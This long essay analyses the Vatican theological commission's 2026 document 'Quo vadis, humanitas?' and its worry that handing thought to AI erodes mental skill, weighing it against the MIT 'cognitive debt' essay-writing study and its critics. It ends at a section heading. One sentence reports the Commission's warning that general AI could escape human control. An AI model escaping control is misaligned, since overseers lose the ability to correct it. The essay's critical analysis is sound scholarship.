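# Cognitive debt and the delegation of thought to machines in the Vatican document "Quo vadis, humanitas?"

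## The document, its authors and the question it raises

*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Humanity, where are you going?") is a Vatican document about what it means to be human when technology seems able to change that. The International Theological Commission, a body of Catholic theologians that advises the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, published it in March 2026. In 164 numbered paragraphs, the theologians discuss cosmetic surgery, megacities, online exorcisms, the Trinity and the Virgin Mary. In one sentence, they also worry that people who hand calculation, reasoning and translation to machines could lose mental agility and creativity.

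That sentence touches on a dispute that extends well beyond the Church. Some researchers suspect that relying on AI for mental work later weakens people's memory, skill or judgement, an effect they call cognitive debt. Others regard such reliance as ordinary tool use, no more alarming than using a calculator.

### Who wrote it, and what weight it has

Paul VI set up the International Theological Commission in 1969, after a vote of the Synod of Bishops, and John Paul II gave it permanent statutes in *Tredecim Anni*, a letter of August 1982. Its members, ordinarily no more than thirty, are theologians from different countries and schools of thought. The pope appoints them for five years at a time and may reappoint them. The cardinal who heads the doctrinal office presides, and he or the pope decides what they study. Technology is an unusual subject for the Commission. Its list of its work has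 thirty-one earlier entries, from 1969 to 2025, on subjects such as the fate of infants who die unbaptised and the Council of Nicaea, and none of their titles mentions technology.

A sub-commission of nine theologians, chaired by the priest Javier Prades López, drafted *Quo vadis, humanitas?* The sub-commission and the full Commission discussed it between 2022 and 2025, so the work began at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The drafters give 19 August 2025 as the date they consulted the web pages in their footnotes. The latest text they cite is a papal exhortation of October 2025, so nothing published in 2026 could have informed their view of how AI affects its users.

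The members approved the text unanimously at their plenary session in 2025. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, their president, then obtained Pope Leo XIV's approval and authorised publication on 9 February 2026. The Holy See Press Office released *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) on 4 March, at first only in Italian, as the news site Zeale noted in *Vatican releases document on Christian anthropology and the future of humanity*. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese translations followed.

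Leo XIV's approval allowed the Commission to publish *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, but the text remains the Commission's advice rather than the pope's own teaching, so it binds Catholics less than his approval might suggest. The Church's teaching office, called the magisterium, belongs to the pope and the bishops, and John Paul II defined the Commission's task as helping that office. His statutes also separate two grades of text. If a majority of the members approve a document, the Commission may publish it as its own, provided the Holy See sees no difficulty. If they approve a text only in general terms, it may appear as the personal work of its members and does not commit the Commission. *Quo vadis, humanitas?* belongs to the higher grade because the members approved it *in forma specifica*, which means they voted on the text as it stands and not just on its general content.

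In an encyclical, by contrast, the pope teaches in his own name, and Catholics owe such teaching a religious assent even when he defines no dogma. Ten weeks after the Commission's text came out, Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, which covers much of the same ground. It has sections on transhumanism and posthumanism, on the role of schools, and on AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance.

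A Catholic can therefore reject one of the Commission's arguments without rejecting Church teaching. However, much of the document is quoted from councils and popes, and those passages keep whatever authority they had in the original. The sentence about delegating thought has no such backing. It is the theologians' own judgement, and the only footnote in that paragraph cites research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Whether to accept it depends on the reasons and evidence for it.

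### What fills the 164 paragraphs

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* marks the anniversary of *Gaudium et spes* ("Joy and hope"), the constitution on the Church in the modern world. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, issued it on 7 December 1965. The International Theological Commission credits the Council with the first systematic account, at that level of authority, of the human being in the light of Christ. The Council also treated technology as part of how humanity develops itself, and the Commission accepts this idea and traces it through later popes. Paul VI wrote in 1967 that people are truly human only if they are masters of their own actions and architects of their own progress. John Paul II wrote in 1979 that humanity seems under threat from what it produces, especially the products of the intellect. None of this is hostile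 to machines, and the Commission begins its own survey of recent technology by acknowledging the good it does.

The document has four chapters, each built around one idea. The first is about development. Nobody can call a change progress without some ideal of what people should become, so the theologians ask what ideal lies behind the present rush of invention. In the second, they describe life as a vocation, in which a person answers a call from God that comes before any plan of his or her own. The person answers it in a particular time and place, within a family and a people. The third is about identity, which they see as both a gift and a task. They compare forming an identity to sewing a suit to one's own measure rather than putting on a ready-made uniform.

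The last idea is the "dramatic condition" of human life. The theologians mean that people become who they are through free choices in a history that can go wrong. People also live with tensions that they cannot abolish, between matter and spirit, man and woman, individual and community, and the finite and the infinite. The Commission criticizes its main opponents for trying to abolish these tensions.

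Those opponents are transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human condition, such as ageing and death. Transhumanists keep human beings at the centre and want more of what people already value, such as longer life, sharper minds and stronger bodies. Posthumanism, as the Commission uses the word, is the view that there is no distinct human form that deserves to be preserved. A posthumanist in this sense would rather stop treating the line between humans and machines as important than perfect humanity. The theologians admit that both definitions are fluid and that some transhumanists move towards the posthumanist position.

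The Commission argues that both movements start from resentment of the human condition as it is, and of the body in particular. It calls their dream of perfection elitist and says this dream could split humanity into an enhanced class and a remainder with no future. It adds that followers of the dream tend to dismiss religion as an obstacle to research. The Commission contrasts this with the Christian idea of divinisation, in which God raises people above themselves by grace, without technical means. It borrows a verb for this from Dante, *transumanar*, to pass beyond the human.

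The Commission is too quick to describe the transhumanist attitude to scientific progress as "naively uncritical". It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the footnote. His transhumanism may have other faults, but he has spent much of his career on the ways advanced technology might destroy humanity.

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* gives little space to delegated thinking, which appears only in paragraph 46. Artificial intelligence is mentioned by name in eleven of the 164 paragraphs. Six of these are consecutive and cover data processing, automated decisions about loans, medical care and prison sentences, social control, and the prospect of a general AI that could replace human intelligence across the board. The theologians decline to analyse the different kinds of AI and refer readers to *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025. The phrase "cognitive debt"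 occurs only in a footnote, in the title of a study. "Critical thinking" occurs once, in a passage about hurried online contact, and "chatbot" does not occur.

Early press coverage also emphasized other themes. *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (Mares, 2026), written for the Catholic agency OSV News, led with the danger that people who put total trust in technology will exchange the living God for a "virtual God". On the day of release, Piro's *The International Theological Commission (ITC): Humanity's future lies in relationship, not technology* presented the document as a response to "the era of artificial intelligence and posthumanism". The document's official subtitle mentions neither AI nor posthumanism, only "certain scenarios for the future of humanity".

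The worry about delegating thought to machines is a small part of a large argument, and the most ordinary part. The theologians concede that transhumanist transformation may seem a remote possibility, but students already ask machines to do their homework.

### Handing thought to a machine

A chatbot is a program that answers in ordinary language. Most today run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce likely continuations of it. A sixteen-year-old who has to write a thousand words on whether the Treaty of Versailles caused the Second World War can type the question into a chatbot and have an essay within a minute.

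This is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. People do it constantly. A shopping list saves the work of remembering, and a calculator saves the arithmetic. But she has handed over more at once: the recall of facts, the choice of a position, the order of the argument and the wording. Her teacher set the essay so that she would practise these.

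She may still think critically. Critical thinking means testing claims, reasons and sources before accepting them, and a person can do that with an essay that someone or something else wrote. Suppose the chatbot's version includes the claim that reparations ruined the German economy. She thinks critically about it if she looks up who has argued this and on what figures, finds that historians disagree, and rewrites the paragraph, but not if she only changes the formatting before handing it in. Because people can offload work and still think critically, evidence that they offload more is not enough to show that they think less.

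The habit might cause two different harms, which ordinary talk of "losing the ability to think" conflates. The first is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The pupil's history teacher, who wrote essays unaided for twenty years, may find himself slow and clumsy without a chatbot after a few years of drafting everything with one. The second is failing to acquire a skill at all, as happens to the pupil if a chatbot writes every essay through which she would have learned to build an argument.

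To show deskilling, a researcher would ideally test the same people before and after a period of reliance on the tool. The pupil has no earlier peak to measure against, so the researcher has to compare her with similar pupils who did the work themselves. Recovery would probably also be harder for her, because the teacher can return to an old habit while she would have to start from the beginning, perhaps at an age when nobody sets her essays any more. The Commission does not separate the two cases. Its verb, "diminish", suits the teacher better, but in the same paragraph it mentions schools and universities, which are full of people in the pupil's position.

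The Commission, the researchers who share its worry and the people who see a chatbot as one more tool disagree on three questions. Does the loss of ability last, or does it disappear once people practise again? Does it depend on how people use the chatbot, so that a student who drafts first and then argues with it keeps an ability that a student who copies will lose? And do people become superfluous when machines reason better than they do? Researchers can learn a good deal about the first two questions from experiments. The third also depends on what one thinks gives a human life its worth, which is the subject of most of the Commission's 164 paragraphs.

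## The Commission's case against delegating thought

The International Theological Commission directly addresses delegating thought in only one sentence of "Quo vadis, humanitas?", in paragraph 46, which states a conclusion with hardly any reasons. The reasons appear in a few other paragraphs, on tools in general and on general AI, and in an older Vatican note on human intelligence. Together they form a more ambitious argument than the common complaint that chatbots make people lazy, and the loss of mental skill is not the theologians' main concern.

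### From motorways to machines that affect thought

The Commission begins its argument by disputing the assumption that technology is only a tool in our hands. In paragraph 31, it observes that many people assume this and therefore think it enough to tell good uses of a technology from harmful ones. If they are right, a school need only forbid cheating with chatbots and can otherwise treat them like dictionaries.

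The Commission replies in paragraph 32 that tools and their users condition each other. People make a tool for some purpose, and the possibilities it opens then change how they imagine and organise their lives. In the Commission's example, once a region has motorways and high-speed trains, work spreads over a larger area, people travel further for it, and family life changes too. People who bought a car to reach the next town sooner were not choosing to create commuter suburbs. The Commission describes these changes without disapproval and mentions the contacts and exchanges that fast travel allows.

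The Commission then turns to "intellectual technologies", its term for tools that affect what and how people think. It lists digital technology, social media and artificial intelligence, and holds that these affect the individual more than cars and trains do. According to paragraph 33, this is because people use such tools to express themselves, form identities and keep up relationships, so a change in the tools also changes how people understand themselves. Digital technology has become an environment in which people live, and they cannot simply put it down when the job is done.

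The claim that tools change their users' habits is hard to deny but weak, because it leaves open whether the change is for the better. The theologians mention "new cognitive and communicative potentialities" in paragraph 33, so the same mutual conditioning might make some people think better. The transport example would have supported their case better if it had dealt with physical fitness. A person who drives everywhere walks less, and after some years may be out of breath on the stairs. That is a loss of ability through disuse, which is what the Commission needs for its later claim about mental agility. The motorway example is about how people arrange their lives and doesn't show any change in what they are able to do. So far, the Commission has a good answer to anyone who thinks the words "only a tool" settle the matter, but no evidence of harm.

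### Three losses in paragraph 46

The Commission begins paragraph 46 by claiming that people seeking knowledge used to develop theories to interpret data and solve problems, but now look for correlations and calculate success rates. For example, a bank's software might find that applicants who type their names in capital letters default on their loans more often. The bank could then refuse them loans without knowing why the pattern holds. The Commission returns to the point in paragraph 68, complaining that people now regard the search for an explanatory cause as out of date.

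The next two sentences contain warnings about three different losses, and it is easy to read them as one.

One concern is the loss of skill. Delegating operations such as calculation, reasoning and translation "could diminish" a person's mental agility and creativity. The Commission does not explain how, but the unstated premise must be that abilities need exercise. Someone who lets a machine translate every letter gets no practice in finding the right French word, and her French becomes slower. "Could" leaves open how often this happens, how large the loss is and whether it lasts. The Italian text released by the Holy See Press Office (2026) has the same conditional, *potrebbe diminuire*, so the caution does not come from the translators. The concern about agility is slightly odd, because in paragraph 69 the Commission objects that online life demands agility and speed at the expense of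 reflection.

Another is the neglect of what the Commission calls critical knowledge, a term it does not define. In the English version, people tend to "overlook" it, but the Italian verb is *superare*, which usually means to go beyond something or leave it behind. The Italian suggests that people neglect critical knowledge because they think they no longer need it, rather than through inattention, and this fits better with the complaint about causes in paragraph 68. Critical knowledge is therefore probably knowledge of why something is so, not just that a pattern holds. If so, it differs from critical thinking. A statistician at the bank may think critically about the capital-letters pattern, testing it severely on fresh data, and still not know why it holds.

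The Commission attributes this neglect of critical knowledge to the general turn towards correlations, and blames delegation only for the loss of skill. A researcher who never uses a chatbot could therefore still come to neglect critical knowledge if others in her field stop asking for explanations.

The Commission's unqualified claim that it is "no longer a question" of developing theories is doubtful, since physicists, historians and epidemiologists still develop them. Its description also fits a credit-scoring program better than a chatbot. A language model has learned from statistical regularities in text, but a pupil who asks one why the Weimar Republic fell gets causes and arguments, some of them perhaps wrong, and no success rate. The Commission seems to have confused how a machine arrives at an answer with the kind of answer it gives.

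The remaining loss, which the Commission calls "the greatest danger", is that human knowledge might shrink to the forms that AI can process, with a strong effect on schools and universities. Questions of meaning, ethics, theology and philosophy, especially questions about what ultimately exists, might be dropped as irrelevant and then treated as subjective or as matters of taste.

### Why the narrowing of knowledge worries them most

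The Commission gives no reason for this ranking, but one is easy to supply. A medical student who relies on software to calculate doses may become slow at arithmetic, but she will notice her slowness when the software fails, and she can practise. Suppose instead that her training consists only of questions that software can score, and nobody asks her whether it is good to prolong the life of a dying patient who wants to stop treatment. She will not notice the gap, because she never learned that the question existed. The hospital will still answer it in practice, perhaps by buying a program that recommends whatever adds the most days of survival.

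This also makes sense of the paragraph's odd claim that AI "could effectively decide what is permissible to know". The people who set examinations, fund research and design courses decide what counts as knowledge, and they might come to prefer questions with computable answers. AI could then influence what counts as knowledge, although a program that ranks treatments makes no such decisions itself.

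The Commission also has a religious reason. It holds that the human mind is made for truth and that the highest truths concern God, so a mind that calculated brilliantly but never wondered why anything exists would have missed its purpose. Here the Commission is applying an older Catholic objection to chatbots. The objection was to scientism, the belief that science can answer every question worth asking. In passages the Commission quotes, Benedict XVI warned in 2009 that technology can draw attention from "why" questions to "how" questions, and Francis wrote in 2013 that people tend to accept as true only what they can build and measure. The objection may be correct, but it does not depend on anything chatbots do.

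Chatbots do not fit this argument very well, because they can "process" theology in the ordinary sense of the word. A user who asks one whether God exists will get Aquinas's arguments, with the standard objections, in a few seconds. The warning about matters of taste is more plausible. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she ought to forgive her father may get a list of considerations and the advice that only she can decide. Someone who receives enough answers like this might conclude that moral questions have no answers and are just matters of preference. Researchers could test whether users draw that conclusion, but the Commission cites nobody who has tried.

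The danger that knowledge might shrink to what AI can process becomes smaller each time engineers extend that range. The Commission can regard the danger as lasting only if there are questions AI can never process, however capable it becomes, and it needs a theory of intelligence to support that claim.

### Knowledge without a body

Paragraph 41 contains the beginnings of such a theory, though it concerns general AI rather than homework. In it, the theologians object to a kind of knowledge "without a body, without limits, without ties, and without moral sense". They say that it "constitutes a threat" to the true good of humanity, without the caution they show about mental agility.

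The Commission uses the term "relational knowledge" for ways of knowing that people acquire only by living. A nurse learns at the bedside what a patient in pain looks like, and is obliged to act when she sees it. Children learn who they are, and what their lives might be for, from parents and teachers who learned it from their own.

Paragraph 41 gives the Commission a reason to object to delegating thought to machines in particular, which the argument about skill does not. Suppose a pupil asks her grandfather, instead of a chatbot, what caused the Second World War, and writes down his answer. She saves about as much effort and gets no more practice at arguing, so if unused abilities weaken, hers weaken in both cases. But her grandfather's father fought in that war, and her grandfather cares what she makes of it. A chatbot might give her a better essay, but it would not give her that personal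 connection or concern.

The paragraph draws on a fuller account of intelligence in *Antiqua et nova*, to which the Commission refers its readers. The central claim of this note, issued in January 2025 by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, is that the word "intelligence" means different things for machines and for people. Engineers call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it arrives at them, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. *Antiqua et nova* holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with others. It concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

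"Quo vadis, humanitas?" takes from Thomas Aquinas a distinction between two ways the same intelligence works. *Ratio* is reasoning, the step-by-step process that leads to a judgement. *Intellectus* is the inward grasp of a truth. Reasoning depends on *intellectus*, because an argument has to start from something a person already sees to be true.

This suggests an argument against delegation that neither the Commission nor the dicasteries spell out, and it is better than any the Commission gives. A person can hand over the steps of an argument, but she has to see for herself why the conclusion follows. A pupil who copies a sound argument about war reparations without grasping why it works has a true conclusion she doesn't understand, even if her mental skills are intact. But if she reads the chatbot's explanation closely and sees why it holds, she understands it as well as if she had found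 it in a book. Aquinas's distinction therefore counts against copying, but not against using a chatbot as a tutor.

The dicasteries also stress the body. The human spirit, they write, does not normally know anything without it, and people learn with and through others. Their examples include the artisan who sees a form in raw material, the friend who knows the right word to say, and what anybody may learn from an illness or a sunset. But a system without a body can still draw on what people have learned through theirs, since, as *Antiqua et nova* itself mentions, the data from which AI systems learn include recorded human experience. A chatbot's paragraph on grief draws on many people who have grieved, much as a doctor who has never had a migraine can treat one by relying on what patients have reported. The dicasteries could fairly answer that the doctor at least knows from the inside what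 pain is, though this probably matters much more for comforting a widow than for translating a contract.

Some of their claims are also less permanent than they seem. They write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which describes the technology of early 2025 and might not hold for later systems. But no test result could count against their denial that AI thinks, because they take human thought to be the act of an embodied person whose soul is open to God. This gives the Commission the reason it needs to believe that some questions will always lie beyond machines, but it will persuade mainly those who already accept the account of the soul. A secular reader can agree that a chatbot experiences nothing and still ask why that should make its answers on ethics worthless.

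The dicasteries are more specific than the Commission about lost skills. They warn in paragraph 81 that extensive use of AI in education could erode students' ability to perform some skills independently. They add that many systems merely provide answers instead of prompting students to reach them, a mechanism the Commission's sentence leaves out. In a separate passage, they write that current approaches to AI can "deskill workers" by forcing them to adapt to the speed and demands of machines. These workers also lose skills, but usually without having chosen to delegate anything. The Commission cites the note seven times, but never specifically for these warnings. The narrowest citation that includes the passages on education is in a footnote to a quotation about fake news, and the only one that includes the passage on work spans fifty-five paragraphs.

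### What the Commission offers as evidence

Most of the 200 footnotes in *Quo vadis, humanitas?* cite popes, councils, saints, theologians and philosophers. Only note 57, to paragraph 46, cites an experiment. It refers to "various recent studies by MIT" and names one, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, about people who wrote essays with the help of ChatGPT.

The note is in the wrong place. It follows the sentence about the narrowing of knowledge, while the sentence about agility and creativity has no note. An experiment on essay writing may be evidence about mental skills, but it is not evidence that universities are losing interest in theology. The note has the same position in the Italian text. Perhaps the drafters meant it to cover the whole passage, or placed it there because the sentence ends by mentioning schools and universities. Even if a generous reader moved it back one sentence,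 it would support only a claim about writing essays, and the Commission's claim also covers calculation and translation.

Elsewhere in the argument, the theologians cite works of cultural criticism and philosophy. For their claim in paragraph 69 that dependence on complex technological systems makes people feel powerless, they cite a 1985 Italian edition of a book by the American social critic Christopher Lasch, written before the web existed. They cite no source for their claims that tools and users condition each other and that correlations have replaced theories.

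The main claims differ in how firmly the Commission makes them and in whether evidence could settle them.

| Claim | Paragraph | How firmly the Commission makes it | Could evidence settle it? | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and users condition each other | 32 | Firmly, though users are conditioned only "to some extent" | Yes | None |
| Intellectual technologies affect the individual more than transport does | 32 | Firmly | Yes, given a measure of "impact" | None |
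| Finding correlations has replaced developing theories | 46 | Firmly | Yes | None |
| Delegation weakens agility and creativity | 46 | "Could diminish" | Yes | None for this sentence |
| People neglect critical knowledge | 46 | As a "risk" and a tendency | Partly, given a definition | None |
| Knowledge shrinks to what AI can process | 46 | As a "danger"; some questions "may be excluded" | Whether it happens, yes; whether it would be the greatest loss, no | The MIT study |
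| Knowledge without a body, ties or moral sense threatens humanity's good | 41 | Firmly | No, it depends on a view of what is good for people | *Antiqua et nova*, on technology and true progress |

The Commission is right to be careful in its claim about agility and creativity, since it had one experiment to go on. It should have been as careful in its claim about theories and correlations, because that claim is at least as open to evidence and much of the paragraph's first warning depends on it.

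### Two Catholic readings

Catholic commentators have taken the argument in different directions. Tommaso Scandroglio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale, una conoscenza amputata e di parte* ("Artificial intelligence, an amputated and partisan knowledge"), builds on paragraphs 41 and 46. He quotes the passage about the greatest danger but leaves out the sentence about mental agility. He argues that if people delegated knowledge to AI alone, that knowledge would be incomplete, because it would lack what grandparents tell grandchildren and friends confide to each other. In his view it would also be false, because it would be artificial and detached from the person, who is flesh, heart and soul.

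The first half of this is a vivid paraphrase of the Commission, but the second half goes well beyond it and does not follow. A railway timetable is no less true because a computer compiled it. The Commission says that disembodied knowledge threatens humanity's good, and such knowledge might do so even if all of it were correct.

Scandroglio then attributes the narrowing of knowledge to the material AI systems learn from. He writes that chatbots draw mostly on the internet, while humanity has stored most of its knowledge on paper. By his account, AI has practically no direct access to this knowledge and draws on books only through summaries and critical comments.

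This is wrong as a description of training data. OpenAI's 2020 description of GPT-3 listed two collections of digitised books among the training texts. In a June 2025 copyright ruling, United States federal judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, had the bindings cut off and the pages scanned, and drawn on its digital library to train its models. The ruling also covered millions of other books that the company had downloaded from pirate sites. Authors sued because the full text of their books had been included.

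A weaker version of Scandroglio's claim holds, because nobody has scanned most of the world's parish registers, private letters and local newspapers, and books in small languages are scarcer online than books in English. AI companies do not publish full lists of the texts they use, so outsiders cannot measure the gaps. But these gaps would not explain why theology in particular should disappear, since the Bible, the *Summa Theologiae* and the Vatican's own documents are free to read on the web. Scandroglio has also changed the problem into one that more scanning would solve. The problem the Commission describes would remain even if a model had learned from every book ever printed, because the theologians think that some knowledge does not come from processing text.

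His other charge is that chatbots are biased. He argues that the owners of the big technology companies are liberal, as is most of what people post online, and that chatbots reproduce this slant. The Vatican texts give him some support, though neither says the bias is liberal. The Commission asks in paragraph 40 what biases and power systems influence AI, and the dicasteries write that technological products reflect the worldview of those who develop, own, use and regulate them. As evidence of the slant, Scandroglio invites readers to ask ChatGPT about abortion and homosexuality, but he reports no answers. His description of the prevailing outlook as "subjectivist" is apt, however, because a chatbot that presented every moral question as a matter of personal choice would be doing roughly what the Commission fears.

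Kevin Gallagher says less about what chatbots know. His essay *Almost a Blasphemy* first appeared in Commonweal (2026), an American Catholic magazine, and Catholic Outlook (2026) reprinted it in May with a subtitle about the Commission's "stark warning about AI". The subtitle is a little misleading, because Gallagher argues that the theologians are less concerned with the technology than with mistaken ideas about human beings. In his reading, the danger is that people will be persuaded that machines can or should replace humanity, not that machines will actually do so. What he calls almost a blasphemy is the eagerness of AI's promoters to replace a society of human beings with functionally equivalent algorithms. That judgment is his own, and he does not discuss lost skills or paragraph 46.

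His reading nevertheless helps to explain that paragraph. If the theologians care most about false beliefs, they would naturally fear a narrowed idea of knowledge more than people becoming slower at arithmetic. He also observes that the Commission and the dicasteries repeatedly discuss control, decisions, accountability and the concentration of power in a few companies. This plausibly explains the worry about what it will be "permissible to know", because if most people learn through systems run by a handful of firms, those firms have some say over which questions get serious answers.

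But Gallagher makes the Commission sound more consistent than it is. It also warns of real effects, such as general AI escaping human control (paragraph 38). A pupil with orthodox views about human dignity can still lose the ability to construct an argument, and correcting her philosophy would not restore it.

He is more convincing when he writes that the Church objects to measuring people by their capabilities. In the Vatican texts, dignity does not depend on any ability, and *Antiqua et nova* gives the unconscious person as an example. The Commission probably still minds if people become less agile or creative because, as the second paragraph of *Quo vadis, humanitas?* puts it, being human is a gift that is also a task. On this view, a person who stops exercising her mind keeps her dignity but neglects something God entrusted to her. For a believer, this could be reason enough to keep in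 practice even if the losses proved small, but other readers will want to know how large the losses are.

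## The research case: what "cognitive debt" means and how it was measured

The experiment in the Commission's footnote comes from the MIT Media Lab. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) described it in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 206-page preprint (a paper released before peer review). They posted it online on 10 June 2025, ten weeks before the Vatican drafters consulted their web sources. The Commission does not use the term "cognitive debt", but the phrase is in the preprint's subtitle, so there is some basis for linking the Vatican document to the idea.

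### A saving now and a cost later

Kosmyna's team uses "cognitive debt" for a condition in which people repeatedly rely on an outside system, such as a chatbot, instead of making the effort to think independently. Tec de Monterrey, a Mexican university, quotes the definition in an article on generative AI and adds that the team expects people to put off mental effort now and later become less able to inquire critically, less creative and easier to manipulate.

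Programmers were already using the debt metaphor, which Ward Cunningham coined in 1992, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recounts. A team that ships immature code saves time at first, but the flaws can slow later work until development almost stops.

The comparison with debt implies more than delayed harm. Borrowing can be sensible, because the borrower gets something of value. A student who lets a chatbot write up a routine lab report in the week of her grandmother's funeral, and learns the method the week after, has probably borrowed sensibly. If she does it every week, she owes more, though she can repay the debt by practising. Unlike a bank's customers, she gets no statement showing how much she owes, or whether she owes anything. A household that buys a dishwasher saves effort every evening and never has to make it up later. Calling delegated thinking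 a debt assumes that mental effort is different, which researchers need to show.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026), a mathematical model of how people use AI, takes the comparison literally. It assigns each person two quantities. Cognitive capital, *k*, is her ability to reason and check things without AI. Cognitive debt, *b*, is the work she has produced with AI but could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. A pupil who hands in ten chatbot essays and could defend only four of them has a debt of six. In each period, a person chooses *a*, the fraction of demanding steps she hands over to AI, and *x*, the amount of deliberate practice she does to reduce the debt. If the pupil uses the chatbot only as a tutor that makes her reason for herself, *a* is zero, however many hours she spends with it.

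In the model, a person's debt can rise while her abilities stay the same. If a manager signs more and more machine-translated contracts in languages she never learned, she loses no skill, but the amount of work she cannot check grows. That is a danger to her firm, but a different one from the weakening of the mind that worries the Commission.

Other writers have extended the term further. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey applies it to teams whose members no longer share an understanding of their own program. Another article called *Cognitive Debt* includes costs to attention and mental health, and defines the debt as a delayed cost, distinct from cognitive offloading. By contrast, *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for people who offload thinking to AI, takes the MIT team's term to mean reduced brain activity during the task.

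If "cognitive debt" means lower brain activity while using a tool, everyone who saves effort is immediately in debt, and no later test of their abilities could show otherwise. The term is more useful for the supposed later loss of ability. To establish that loss, researchers need to show that people make less effort with a chatbot, that they then do worse without it than they otherwise would have, and that the shortfall grows with use.

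### Three groups and an essay

Kosmyna's team recruited 54 people from several large academic institutions near one another and split them into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another could use a search engine, and the third, which the researchers call "Brain-only", had no tools.

The essay questions came from the SAT, the American university entrance test. One was whether our achievements must benefit others to make us truly happy. Participants had twenty minutes for each essay, and some complained about the time. The limit made a chatbot tempting. Everyone wrote in three separate sessions, using the same tool, or no tool, each time.

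The researchers recorded participants' brain activity as they wrote and interviewed them afterwards. They also compared the language of the essays by computer and had the essays marked by human teachers and a purpose-built AI judge.

Eighteen of the 54 participants returned for a fourth session, about four months after the start, and switched conditions. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without any tool, and nine who had always written unaided now used ChatGPT. All of them wrote on a topic they had already covered. Only this session can provide evidence about a debt, because it was the only one in which people who had relied on a chatbot had to write without it.

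### What the electrodes recorded

Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many nerve cells. Researchers sort the rhythms in the signal into bands by speed. Theta waves rise and fall about four to eight times a second, alpha waves about eight to twelve times, and beta waves about twelve to thirty times.

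Analysts estimate connectivity statistically from these signals. If the rhythm at an electrode over the forehead regularly helps predict the rhythm over the back of the head a moment later, they count a connection from the first to the second. Strong connectivity shows that activity in different places is coordinated, but not what the activity is for or whether the person is thinking well.

In the first three sessions, the people without tools had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, followed by the search engine group and then the chatbot users. *What the Studies Say About How AI Affects Your Brain*, a research survey in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, puts the gap between chatbot users and unaided writers at up to 55 per cent. That figure is the largest difference, not the typical one.

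The most detailed published criticism is *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), by four psychologists and epidemiologists in Vienna and Dresden. It praises the team for a valuable dataset but argues that the summary's claim that brain activity fell steadily as the amount of help increased is a simplification. In its count, the chatbot users had more significant connections in the beta band than the people who had no tools. In some bands, the chatbot users also had stronger connectivity than the search engine group.

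Some accounts of the study infer how participants were thinking from the direction of the connections. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, the frontal cortex of chatbot users seemed mainly to send information to lower-level regions, a sign that they were filtering the machine's suggestions instead of forming ideas of their own. This pattern fits editing a chatbot's draft, but other mental activities can produce it too, so it doesn't establish what the users were doing. The researchers admit on their website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, that EEG locates activity imprecisely, particularly deep in the brain, and they plan to use another kind of scanner next.

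### Quotations, authorship and marks

The result that most impressed the public came from a quotation test rather than from brain recordings. Minutes after the first session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. Fifteen of the eighteen chatbot users could not do it correctly, compared with two of eighteen in each of the other groups. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten thousand experiments, so the small sample is not much of an objection to this result.

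The likely explanation is that people remember sentences they have composed better than sentences they have pasted, because composing makes them search for the words. Chow, reporting on the study for TIME, writes that ChatGPT users often resorted to copying and pasting by the end.

The gap appeared in the first session, so it cannot be the result of a habit formed during the experiment or of effort saved over several months. It shows what happens when a person does not write her own essay, and it would probably have appeared if a friend had dictated the text.

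Stanković and colleagues also argue that the search engine group contradicts the idea that more delegation brings more debt. These people relied on an outside tool, yet they could quote their essays just as well as people who had no tool. Kosmyna's team could fairly answer that someone who looks up facts still writes her own sentences, so she has delegated less of the work that the test measures. But that answer narrows the claim from relying on tools to having a tool do the writing.

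Quoting is a poor measure of learning. A student may fully understand an argument about loyalty without recalling a sentence of it word for word. The chatbot's sentences may also have been more complex and harder to memorise, as the critics observe. The researchers asked participants about their argument, which would have been a better test of whether they had engaged with the subject, but did not report the results.

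After the first session, sixteen of the eighteen unaided writers said that the essay was entirely their own, and the other two claimed 90 per cent of it. Nine chatbot users also claimed full ownership, but three said that the essay was not theirs at all, which nobody in the other two groups said. Only six search engine users claimed full ownership, fewer than in the chatbot group, though several others claimed 70 or 90 per cent. The published answers cover fifteen of the chatbot users and thirteen of the search engine users, and Stanković's team complains that the paper does not explain why some answers are missing.

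Kosmyna's team interprets these answers as a sign that participants felt less agency over their own thinking. A simpler interpretation is that they were telling the truth. Someone who lets ChatGPT write two thirds of an essay and then says it is only partly theirs is right. It would be more worrying if they claimed all of it, as half of the chatbot group did.

The essay marks add the least to the research case. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers say that chatbot users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", but the corresponding list on the website has "scoring" in place of "behavioral". The two English teachers who marked the essays found many of those written with the chatbot "soulless". However, Stanković's team sees no strong evidence that using the chatbot made people perform worse, and asks for a more systematic comparison of essay quality.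 Even a large difference in marks would be weak evidence about anyone's mind, because a teacher who marks an essay written with ChatGPT is marking the person and the program together.

The linguistic result is a little more relevant to the Commission's worry about creativity. Essays within the chatbot group resembled one another in the names they mentioned, the phrases they used and how they divided the topic. But the researchers found this sort of uniformity in all three groups. People who search the same web pages or went to the same few universities evidently also write similar essays.

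### The session that was supposed to show a debt

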